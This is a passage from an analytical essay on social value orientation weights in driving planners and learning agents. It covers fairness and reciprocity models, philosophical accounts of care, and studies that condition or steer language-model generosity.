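|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0 | 0 | −593.4 |
| One weight, as in SVO | 0.212 | 0.212 | −574.5 |
| A weight only when ahead | 0.422 | 0 | −527.9 |
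| Separate weights | 0.423 | −0.014 | −527.7 |
| Separate weights and reciprocity | 0.424 | 0.023 | −523.1 |

A single weight improves on the selfish model by 19 points, and separate weights for being ahead and behind add another 47. The single weight gives an angle of 15°, a compromise between 36° when ahead and about −1° when behind. The model in the third row fits almost as well as the one in the fourth, with only one parameter, the same number as SVO. Most of the improvement in these games therefore comes from taking account of who is ahead.

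Adding a second weight improved the model's predictions only slightly. The typical probability that the model gave to a person's actual choice rose from 53% with one weight to 56% with two, where guessing would give 50%. The improvement is small partly because the model gives everyone the same weights. It also depends on the games, which Charness and Rabin chose to separate competing theories. If the chooser had been ahead in every game, a second weight would have shown no benefit.

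Newer evidence confirms that the weight falls when a person is behind, but suggests that it falls further than earlier estimates indicated. Fehr and Charness report a 2022 meta-analysis by Nunnari and Pozzi, which combined 297 estimates from 41 articles. In Dictator Games, the average weight was 0.387 (an angle of 32°) for people who were ahead and −0.266 (−12°) for people who were behind. In games where both players make decisions, the averages were 0.214 (15°) and −0.727 (−23°). People seem to resent being behind more when they see the other person as an opponent, though reactions to the other player's moves may also affect these estimates.

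Results also depend on who is tested. In the studies that Fehr and Charness compare, one common test classified 7–12% of students as inequality-averse, but 23–68% of people in broad population samples. Another method, which measures how much people favour equality over a larger total payoff, gives a smaller difference in the same direction, with 47% of Americans under 40 leaning towards equality, compared with 20–37% in three groups of students (Fehr and Charness, 2025, *Supplemental Appendix for Social Preferences*). Charness and Rabin's results may therefore understate how much drivers care about equality, because they tested mostly students and drivers are more like the general population.

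The optional slider items cannot detect a dislike of being behind, so they would not fill this gap. All nine lines slope downwards, so a person who is behind gains money by moving towards equality, and a selfish person would make the same choice. To reveal the dislike, a questionnaire has to let people pay to reduce the other person's payoff. This is one reason Fehr and Charness leave SVO measures out of their review of how common each motive is.

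A model can keep a single weight and still allow for some concern about equality. *Social redistribution of pain and money* tests a "social discounting" model, which applies the weights to each person's utility instead of to the money. If utility is the square root of the payoff, each extra unit is worth less to someone who already has a lot. A person with equal weights then prefers 50/50 to 100/0, although the totals are the same. But on item 12 this person picks 100/90 over 91.7 each, and they never pay to make someone else worse off. The approach suits people with a mild preference for equality, but not people who reject unfair offers.

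### How the other person has behaved

The weight also depends on what the other person has done. *Reciprocity as an individual difference* (Ackermann, Fleiß and Murphy, 2013) reports a study in which 148 people chose among the four standard splits without being told that anyone would see their choice. Another 148 people then completed the Slider Measure five times, once for an unknown person and once for each of the four choices the other person could have made.

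| Other person's earlier choice (own payoff first) | Average slider score towards that person |
|---|---|
| Unknown | 21.1° |
| Competitive (85/15) | 12.4° |
| Individualistic (100/50) | 17.7° |
| Prosocial (85/85) | 28.7° |
| Altruistic (50/100) | 28.5° |

People would give up an estimated 0.42 units to give an unknown person one unit, compared with 0.25 for a competitive person and 0.58 for a prosocial one. These figures are tangents of slider scores, so they are only rough exchange rates, but the differences between them are large. People treated an altruist no better than someone who had shared equally.

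Reactions varied widely between participants. About 10% gave the same answers for everyone, and 24% were more generous to the competitive person than to an unknown one, which is the opposite of reciprocity. The design may also have exaggerated the average effect. Participants answered for all four people in turn, and first had to write down what they thought of each one, which may have encouraged them to treat the four differently.

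Charness and Rabin avoided this problem by comparing different groups of people. In Barcelona, 48% of students gave up 25 units so that another player would get 350 more. Only 7% made this sacrifice when the other player had first turned down 550 units for each of them, hoping to get 750. In Berkeley, the share fell from 50% to 18%. Good behaviour by the other player did not raise the share. When the other player had given up 725 or 800 units to give the chooser a chance of earning anything, 38% made the sacrifice, slightly fewer than when the other player had done nothing.

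In both experiments, people became less generous after the other person behaved badly, but the results differ on whether good behaviour makes people more generous. In Charness and Rabin's fitted model, bad behaviour lowers the weight by about 0.11. A person who is ahead would then give up one unit only if the other person gained at least 2.2, up from 1.4.

A vehicle's own driving can therefore change the weight other people give it. A driver who would open a gap for a car that signals and waits may close it to one that has sped past the queue. A planner that treats φ as fixed leaves out this effect of pushing in. It may also estimate a low angle for a driver who has just been cut off, then wrongly predict that the driver will be selfish towards everyone else.

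### Friends, strangers and rivals

People also weigh payoffs differently depending on their relationship with the other person. Ackermann and colleagues cite a 1966 study by Sawyer in which people's orientations differed greatly depending on whether the recipient was a friend, an unknown person or an antagonist. They also describe a 2013 experiment in which Palestinians playing an Ultimatum Game rejected offers from Israelis significantly more often than offers from other Palestinians.

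Some of this may be reciprocity over a longer period, since people usually see someone as an antagonist because of something that person did. Whatever the cause, people's answers to a questionnaire about a stranger are a poor guide to how they treat a friend. This hardly matters on a highway, where nearly everyone is a stranger, but it matters more for a household robot that has to predict how family members will treat each other. The planner by Buckman and colleagues could represent such differences, because it gives each driver a separate angle towards every other vehicle, but it would need information about who is friends with whom.

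### What the ratio leaves out

The angle depends only on the ratio of the two weights, so weights of 1 on one's own payoff and 0.5 on the other person's give the same angle, about 27°, as weights of 0.1 and 0.05. The overall scale of the weights makes no difference if utility depends only on the two payoffs.

The size of the two weights matters once utility includes something they don't scale, such as the risk of a fine. Two drivers with the same SVO angle can then act differently. Suppose that crossing a solid line is worth 4 units to a driver and 2 units to the driver behind, and that the risk of a fine counts as a loss of 1. For a driver who puts a weight of 1 on their own payoff and 0.5 on the other driver's, crossing is worth 4 + 1 − 1 = 4, so the driver crosses. For a driver with weights of 0.1 and 0.05, it is worth 0.4 + 0.1 − 1 = −0.5, so the driver stays in the lane.

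In this example, the driver with smaller weights is the more law-abiding one. With a different third term, that driver can be the more dangerous one, like the reckless drivers that *SocialDriveGen* (2025) distinguishes from selfish ones. The system generates simulated traffic for testing autonomous vehicles, and its reward function adds a second setting, λ, to the angle:

R = λ · [cos(φ) · own safety and comfort + sin(φ) · other's safety and comfort] + task reward

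A driver earns the task reward for completing a manoeuvre, such as a lane change. Suppose a sudden lane change earns a task reward of 1 but lowers the driver's own safety and comfort by 2. A selfish driver with φ at 0° and λ at 1 gets −2 + 1 = −1 and waits. A reckless driver with the same φ but λ at 0.3 gets −0.6 + 1 = 0.4 and changes lanes.

The developers generated traffic with five combinations of the two settings. An "engagement" is a scenario in which two vehicles reach a point where they would collide within four seconds if neither changed course.

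| λ | φ | Scenarios with an engagement | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 67.3% | 0.37 |
| 1 | 45° | 63.6% | 0.48 |
| 1 | −45° | 72.7% | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0° | 65.5% | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 0° | 69.1% | 0.69 |

Lowering λ from 1 to 0.3 nearly doubled the task reward, a larger change than either change in φ produced. The effect of φ on engagements is less certain. The percentages all match whole numbers of scenarios out of 55, and if the test had 55 scenarios, the differences between the first three rows come from two or three scenarios each. The experiment shows that a designer can use λ to produce a kind of driver that φ alone cannot. Nobody estimated λ from real driving, so the results don't show how much real drivers differ in it.

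### Altruism and fairness in learning agents

Designers can also combine motives in agents that learn by trial and error. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, a conference manuscript that appeared online in July 2026, did this with the function

U = [α · own^ρ + (1 − α) · other^ρ]^(1/ρ)

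Here α is the weight on the agent's own reward, and ρ (not the same as Charness and Rabin's ρ) controls how much the agent cares about fairness. At ρ = 1 the function is an ordinary weighted sum, as in SVO, and lower values penalize unequal rewards. The researchers used α = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2 in their main test. With these settings, an agent values a split of 5 each at 5, giving all 10 to the other agent at 1.7, and keeping all 10 at 0.02. With an ordinary weighted sum and the same α, the values would be 5, 7 and 3.

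The test used a game called Cleanup, in which two agents collect apples that grow back only if one of them cleans a nearby river. Cleaning earns no reward, so each agent has an incentive to leave it to the other.

| Agents | Total reward per step | Runs in which both agents cleaned |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness combined | 0.31 | 9 of 10 |
| Equal weights (45°) | 0.18 | 0 of 10 |
| Inequality aversion | 0.14 | 2 of 10 |
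| Selfish | 0.12 | 0 of 10 |

The agents with equal weights cleaned almost as much in total as the combined ones, but one agent did all the cleaning while the other collected the apples. A weighted sum gives them no reason to change this arrangement, since at 45° an apple counts the same whichever agent collects it. The combined agents shared the work and got more apples from each unit of cleaning.

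However, this comparison doesn't isolate fairness. The combined agents put a weight of 0.3 on their own reward and 0.7 on the other's, which corresponds to an angle of 67°, so they were also more altruistic than the agents at 45°. Wei and colleagues also searched for the values of α and ρ that worked best for the combined agents, while the agents at 45° had fixed equal weights.

A second experiment gives a better comparison with pure altruism (ρ = 1). With α fixed at 0.3, lowering ρ from 1 to −0.2 barely changed the total amount of cleaning, but the agents shared the work and rewards more equally. With ρ fixed at 0.6, increasing the weight on the other agent led to more cleaning, but at the most altruistic setting the agents no longer shared equally. In this game, altruism mainly determined the total amount of cleaning, while fairness determined how the agents divided it.

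The benefit depended on the game. In Harvest, where apples stop growing back if agents pick them too fast, fairness made little difference because the rewards were already nearly equal.

### When the extra parameters are worth having

A vehicle must estimate every added parameter in the few seconds before a merge. An estimator that tries ten values of φ must solve the driving game ten times per update. If it also tried ten values each for a second weight, reciprocity and λ, it would have to solve the game 10,000 times.

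One merge contains too little information to solve this problem, even with more computing power. For example, a driver who opens a gap while ahead of the other car reveals nothing about what they would do when behind. In the studies described in Fehr and Charness's appendix, researchers estimated two parameters per person from that person's 50 choices. Charness and Rabin had at most eight choices per person and considered it difficult to estimate each individual's parameters separately.

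But a vehicle often doesn't need the second weight. As long as a driver stays ahead in payoff, or stays behind, the Fehr–Schmidt and Charness–Rabin functions are weighted sums, and one angle describes them exactly. A single angle is therefore the better choice for predicting the next few seconds of a merge between strangers. The vehicle should not reuse that angle when the driver has fallen behind or has just been cut off.

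Engineers could still get some of the benefit of the richer models by estimating the extra parameters once, for drivers in general. Charness and Rabin got their improvement in fit this way, with the same weights for everyone. A planner could learn from thousands of recorded merges how much the average driver's weight falls after another car pushes in, then estimate only one number for each driver on the road. This would require enough recordings of cars pushing in, and a way to decide when a car has behaved badly.

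Weights that a designer assigns do not have to be estimated. A coordinator that gives cars their turns at an intersection handles each car for long enough to record how long it has waited. Without a weight on equality, the coordinator may keep delaying the same car whenever that lowers the total wait. A separate λ is most useful in simulated traffic, where a developer who can vary only φ will test the vehicle against selfish drivers but may never test it against reckless ones.

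## Whether a weight on payoffs amounts to care

Adding weights for fairness, reciprocity or social distance makes the model fit people's behaviour better, but every version starts from a number for the other person's payoff. The evidence so far supports, with qualifications, the claim that the weight predicts or produces considerate behaviour. However, a good fit to an agent's behaviour can't show whether the agent cares about anyone.

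Sen (1977) argued in *Rational Fools* that if an economist assigns a higher utility to whatever a person chooses, then anyone who chooses consistently, from a "single-minded egoist" to a "raving altruist", appears to maximize their own utility. Utility in this sense summarizes choices without giving the reasons for them. A driver who opens a gap out of kindness and one who does it to feel like a good person may both have an SVO angle of 30°. In a planner, however, the formula produces the behaviour, so we can read the planner's objective from it.

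### Who supplies the other person's number

In the utility formula, sin(φ) multiplies a number that represents the other person's good, and someone other than the agent supplies that number. In the Slider Measure, the experimenter sets it as an amount of money. Respondents don't have to consider what the stranger would like, which is reasonable because nearly everyone can use money. In a planner, the designer supplies the number through a reward function for the other road user, and that function can be wrong.

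Suppose a car approaches a pedestrian who is waiting at the kerb for a friend. Stopping would delay the car's passengers by 3 seconds. The designer assumed that people at a kerb want to cross, so the reward function counts stopping as a 4-second gain for the pedestrian. If the car's angle φ is above about 37°, where tan(φ) is 3/4, it stops and signals the pedestrian to cross. The pedestrian then has to wave it on, a nuisance equivalent to losing 2 seconds. A car at 20° would have driven past without bothering the pedestrian.

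A higher angle makes the car more altruistic, but it also makes this mistake worse. The car would accept a delay of up to 4 · tan(φ) seconds for the imaginary benefit, which is 4 seconds at 45° and about 23 at 80°. Crosato, Shum and colleagues built a similar assumption into their simulated crossing when they rewarded the car for letting a pedestrian cross.

Suppose that of every 100 people at this kerb, 70 want to cross and 30 want to wait. On average, stopping is worth 0.7 · 4 − 0.3 · 2 = 2.2 seconds to the pedestrian. If a car cannot tell who wants to cross, it never stops at 45°, because 2.2 seconds is less than the 3 seconds it would lose, and always stops at 60°. A third car, at 45°, slows down for a second to see whether the person steps forward. If they do, it stops, for the same total delay of 3 seconds. Otherwise it drives on.

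| Car | Pedestrians' total gain | Passengers' total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 45°, cannot tell people apart | 0 s | 0 s |
| 60°, cannot tell people apart | 220 s | 300 s |
| 45°, slows down to look | 280 s | 240 s |

Looking first does more for pedestrians than raising the angle, and it delays the passengers less. (The example assumes that one second of watching is enough to tell, which is generous.)

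The weight still affects whether slowing down to look is worthwhile, which it is only when 2.8 · sin(φ) is larger than 2.4 · cos(φ), at angles above about 41°. Giving weight to other people therefore creates a reason to find out what they want, but the car can act on that reason only if its planner treats the other person's reward as uncertain. The planner by Schwarting and colleagues keeps updating its estimates of how much other drivers weigh each other's rewards, but not its estimate of what is good for them.

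### What care adds to the weight

Darwall (2002), in *Welfare and Rational Care*, describes caring for someone as wanting that person's good for its own sake. He takes a person's good to be what benefits them, which can differ from what they value or prefer, although helping people get what they value is almost always a large part of benefiting them. A pedestrian who wants to cross may be worse off for being waved out if traffic in the next lane isn't stopping. So a planner's estimate of what someone wants can be wrong, and even a correct estimate may not show what would be good for them.

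Darwall goes further and defines welfare in terms of care. He holds that what is good for someone is what one should want for them insofar as one cares about them. A planner works in the opposite order, because it needs a measure of the other person's good before it can apply a weight to it. If Darwall is right, much of what we would call caring consists of working out that measure.

Psychologists have found a similar division through experiments. Batson (2009), in *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans*, traces empathic concern (feelings such as sympathy and compassion for someone in need) to perceiving the need and valuing the person's welfare for its own sake. The SVO angle resembles the valuing, but it does not detect the need. In *An additional antecedent of empathic concern*, Batson, Eklund and colleagues varied how much participants valued a person in need and whether they took that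 person's perspective. Each independently increased concern, which in turn increased helping.

Batson distinguishes imagining how another person feels from imagining how you would feel in their place, and the difference matters for planners. A designer who scores every road user with the same reward function is doing a mechanical version of the second. This is a sensible start when little is known about the other person, but Batson warns that people who imagine themselves in another's place may become absorbed in their own reaction and overlook the other person's need.

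Concern also does not depend on the other person being like oneself. In an experiment that Batson describes, female students read about a volunteer helping "Kayla" recover from a badly broken leg. In different versions, Kayla was a fellow student, a 3-year-old child, a dog or a puppy. The students rated the fellow student as most similar to themselves but felt the least concern for her (4.25 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.42 for the child, 5.22 for the dog and 4.84 for the puppy). People can evidently care about others whose needs are very different from their own, and a reward function copied from their own needs would serve those others badly.

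Understanding other people's interests without putting a positive weight on their payoffs isn't care either. Batson notes that a skilled chess player or negotiator imagines the opponent's position in order to defeat them. A planner with a perfect model of other people's interests and an angle of −45° would be unusually good at obstructing those interests.

Care can also reduce helping. Batson cites research by Mark Sibicky and colleagues in which help brought a short-term benefit but, for half of the participants, also risked harming the recipient later. In that half, participants induced to feel empathic concern helped less. A weighted sum can reproduce this only if the other person's payoff includes the later harm. A planner that looks 5 seconds ahead leaves out harm that occurs after that, so raising φ would produce more of the harmful help.

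### Sympathy and commitment

Sen's essay also distinguishes sympathy from commitment, a distinction Peacock (2019) examines in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*. In sympathy, "concern for others directly affects one's welfare", as when knowing about someone's torture makes you sick. Commitment means acting for a reason that doesn't depend on one's own welfare. A choice meets this test if the person would have made it even if they had expected it to leave them worse off than an alternative. Sen considers acting from sympathy egoistic in an important sense, because a sympathetic person takes pleasure in other people's pleasure and so benefits from helping them.

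The utility formula resembles sympathy because it includes the other person's payoff in the agent's own total. Whether the agent gives way therefore depends on how much it would lose by doing so. If a pedestrian at a zebra crossing gains 4 seconds, a car at 45° gives way only when stopping takes less than 4 seconds, whereas a driver committed to giving way at zebra crossings stops even when it takes 10. Designers can imitate such a commitment with a hard constraint, as they do for collisions, but the constraint is separate from the weight.

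Peacock also argues that sympathy, as Sen defines it, requires knowledge. If A is happier only because A wrongly believes that B is happy, then A's welfare depends on A's belief, not on how B is doing. By that standard, stopping for someone who would rather wait does not meet even the definition of sympathy, no matter how high the car's SVO angle is.

Sen's best-known complaint, quoted in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), is that economists used one preference ordering to reflect a person's interests, represent their welfare, summarize their view of what should be done and describe what they actually do. The same confusion can arise in vehicle planning. If a driver stops at zebra crossings out of commitment and an estimator records this as a high SVO angle, the planner will predict that the driver will also open a gap on the highway, where that commitment doesn't apply.

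### What is the car trying to achieve?

In *Evidence for Altruism*, Batson and Shaw (1991) define altruism as motivation whose ultimate goal, one pursued as an end in itself, is to increase another's welfare. The ultimate goal of egoism is to increase one's own welfare. They insist that the two differ in kind, not in strength, and that altruism need not involve sacrifice. A person who comforts a friend with a hug may be acting altruistically while giving up nothing.

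SVO measures show how much people will give up for others, not why. Someone with a slider score of 50° may be sharing to avoid guilt, while someone at 7.82°, who gives only when it costs them nothing, may do so purely for the stranger's sake. The first person scores far higher, but the scores don't show which of them is altruistic in Batson and Shaw's sense.

Batson and Shaw propose finding out what someone really wants by separating the possible goals and seeing which one the behaviour follows. In their example, Suzie is unusually attentive to her wealthy colleague Frank on the morning before a concert, and Frank can't tell whether she likes him or wants a ticket. Then her father sends her two tickets, and she walks past Frank to invite John, which suggests she wanted a ticket.

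A researcher could do the same with the slider by telling participants that the experimenter will raise the stranger's payoff to 85 whatever they choose. Participants who wanted the stranger to have the money would then have less reason to give up any of their own, while those who wanted to look generous would have as much reason as before.

A planner passes part of this test more easily than a person does. The total it maximizes includes the other road user's reward as an end in itself, so the car gives way even when nobody acknowledges it. If one way of raising that reward is blocked, the solver finds another, and Batson and Shaw list this search for alternatives as a feature of goal-directed motivation. They restrict such motivation to organisms with fairly advanced perception and cognition, so they might not count a planner, but their test can still be applied to one.

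The car fails the test when the number assigned to the pedestrian no longer matches the pedestrian's welfare. Suppose the pedestrian steps back from the kerb and turns to greet the friend. If the reward function still credits crossing, the car keeps waiting, because its behaviour follows the number, just as Suzie's followed the concert.

A designer could fix this case by making the reward depend on which way the pedestrian is facing. The car would then pass this test, but someone could find another case in which the number doesn't match the person's welfare. Batson acknowledges a similar problem in studying people, which he calls the "open set" problem, because a researcher can never be certain of having ruled out every alternative motive. But evidence from many different situations makes the alternatives less plausible, and the same would be true of a car that kept adjusting to what people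 turned out to want.

### Language models with a borrowed orientation

Language models are a useful comparison because they can respond to an orientation without anyone programming the utility formula into them. For *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment in a sequential social dilemma* (October 2026), Saponara, Abels and colleagues gave the six slider items to eight models from OpenAI, Alibaba, Meta and Google, with reasoning mode turned off. For each item, they recorded the probability each model gave to each of the nine options and calculated the scores these implied.

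They then changed the presentation but kept the payoffs the same. One prompt asked the model to choose for itself as a participant, and the other asked it to predict a participant's choice as an expert. They also reversed the order of the options. Scores were higher on average when the models predicted someone else's choice. Most models' scores changed only a little between the two prompts, but GPT-5.4 went from self-interested to prosocial when the options were in their usual order. Reversing the order lowered scores on average, including those of Gemma 4 and GPT-5.4 Nano, but raised GPT-5.4's. On average, the models' own scores had no detectable relation to how they played a game.

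The game was the Centipede Game, in which two players take turns to stop or pass while a pot grows from 40 to 240 units over six turns. Whoever stops gets 75% of the pot, and the other player gets the rest. If nobody stops, both players get nothing in one version and equal shares in the other. If a player expects the other to stop on the next turn, passing on the first turn lowers their own payoff by 10 and raises the other's by 50, so the utility formula predicts that anyone with an angle above about 11° will pass. On the fifth turn, passing lowers their own payoff by 90 and raises the other's by 130, so the threshold is about 35°. The formula therefore predicts that people with higher angles will pass more often, and that everyone will become more likely to stop as the game goes on.

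Saponara and colleagues took 56 patterns of slider answers from people who had played the game. They told each model that it, or the participant it was predicting, had given those answers, and instructed it to play accordingly. The models' play then largely matched both predictions. When weighted by how common each pattern was among people, it also came closer to human play. The average gap between the models' and people's chances of stopping shrank by 25% in the version that could end with nothing, by 36% in the version that could end equally, and by 70% in the best case.

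Models that moved closer to people's behavior did not always match it well. In the version of the game that could end with nothing, tossing a coin on every turn matched people better than six of the eight models did. In the other version, GPT-5.4 Mini matched people best, but it had less than a 23% chance of passing a test of whether it understood the game. Along with the answers, the prompt included the score and the name of the type, so a model may have responded more to the word "prosocial" than to the pattern of answers.

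Even so, the experiment shows that an orientation can work as a setting in a system that has no stable orientation of its own. This is useful for simulating a varied population, but it is also a reason not to treat a model's slider score as evidence of what the model cares about.

Researchers can also change how much a model gives by altering its internal activity. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (first released April 2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues studied a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, playing the Dictator Game. It gave away 49.1% of its money when the prompt called it generous, 22.1% when the prompt called it selfish, and 46.4% when the prompt used neither word. Using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler "features", they identified the 2,048 features that differed most strongly and consistently between the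 generous and selfish prompts.

To test whether these features affected giving, Zhang and colleagues kept the generous prompt but replaced the activity of some features with the values recorded under the selfish prompt. Doing this for 328 features that were relatively more active in multi-step reasoning tasks cut giving by 10.3 percentage points. Doing it for the same number of features chosen at random from a less relevant group cut giving by only 0.6 points.

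They then tried to control the model's generosity by adding or subtracting the generous pattern while it answered a neutral prompt. This also worked in games they had not used to find the pattern. In a Trust Game, where an investor sends money that may or may not come back, the model invested 16.4% of its money normally, 43.2% with the pattern added, and 2.8% with it subtracted. Answers to three arithmetic puzzles hardly changed, so adding the pattern doesn't simply make the model produce bigger numbers.

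This looks like an SVO angle inside the model, but a result from the Ultimatum Game fits badly. Turning the dial towards generosity also raised the smallest offer the model would accept, and putting more weight on the proposer's money gives no reason to refuse an offer. In the Dictator Game, turning the dial up moved the model towards an equal split. The dial may therefore control something closer to a norm of equal sharing than a weight on the other player's payoff. In all these games, the prompt states what the other player stands to gain, so neither study tests whether a model would notice a need or ask what someone wanted.

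### Where considerate behaviour is enough

An engineer may fairly reply that a car doesn't need to care. Batson and Shaw separate helping from the motive behind it, and a driver stuck at the end of a ramp benefits from a gap no matter why another car leaves it. On this view, φ is a design tool and should be compared with other design tools.

The SVO angle does well in that comparison. As long as the two rewards share a scale, a regulator or a passenger can understand what an angle of 45° means for the people in the car, and object to it. An engineer can change the angle without rebuilding the planner, then run the same thousand merges at 20°, 45° and 70° and count the delays. Finding the features in Llama took an elaborate search, and adjusting them changed more than generosity. A system that tried to work out what every stranger wanted would also be harder to check, and its guesses could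 be worse than a simple assumption.

This defence applies to tasks in which what is good for the other person is nearly the same for everyone and becomes clear within seconds. Merging is the best example, because almost every driver at the end of a ramp wants to join the traffic. Taking turns at an intersection and leaving a comfortable distance are similar. The defence also applies to simulated traffic, where the developer decides what each driver wants, and to predictions a few seconds ahead.

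The pedestrian at the kerb is a borderline case. A weight on the pedestrian's payoff is adequate if the car also checks for signs that the person wants to cross and follows a fixed rule at zebra crossings.

The defence does not cover work in which the main task is finding out what someone wants. A household robot might be helping an older person who takes ten minutes to make tea and likes doing it. A reward function that counts minutes saved would treat taking over as a large benefit to the person. At a low angle, the robot might leave the person alone because it had other chores to do, but at 80° it would put those chores aside and make the tea.
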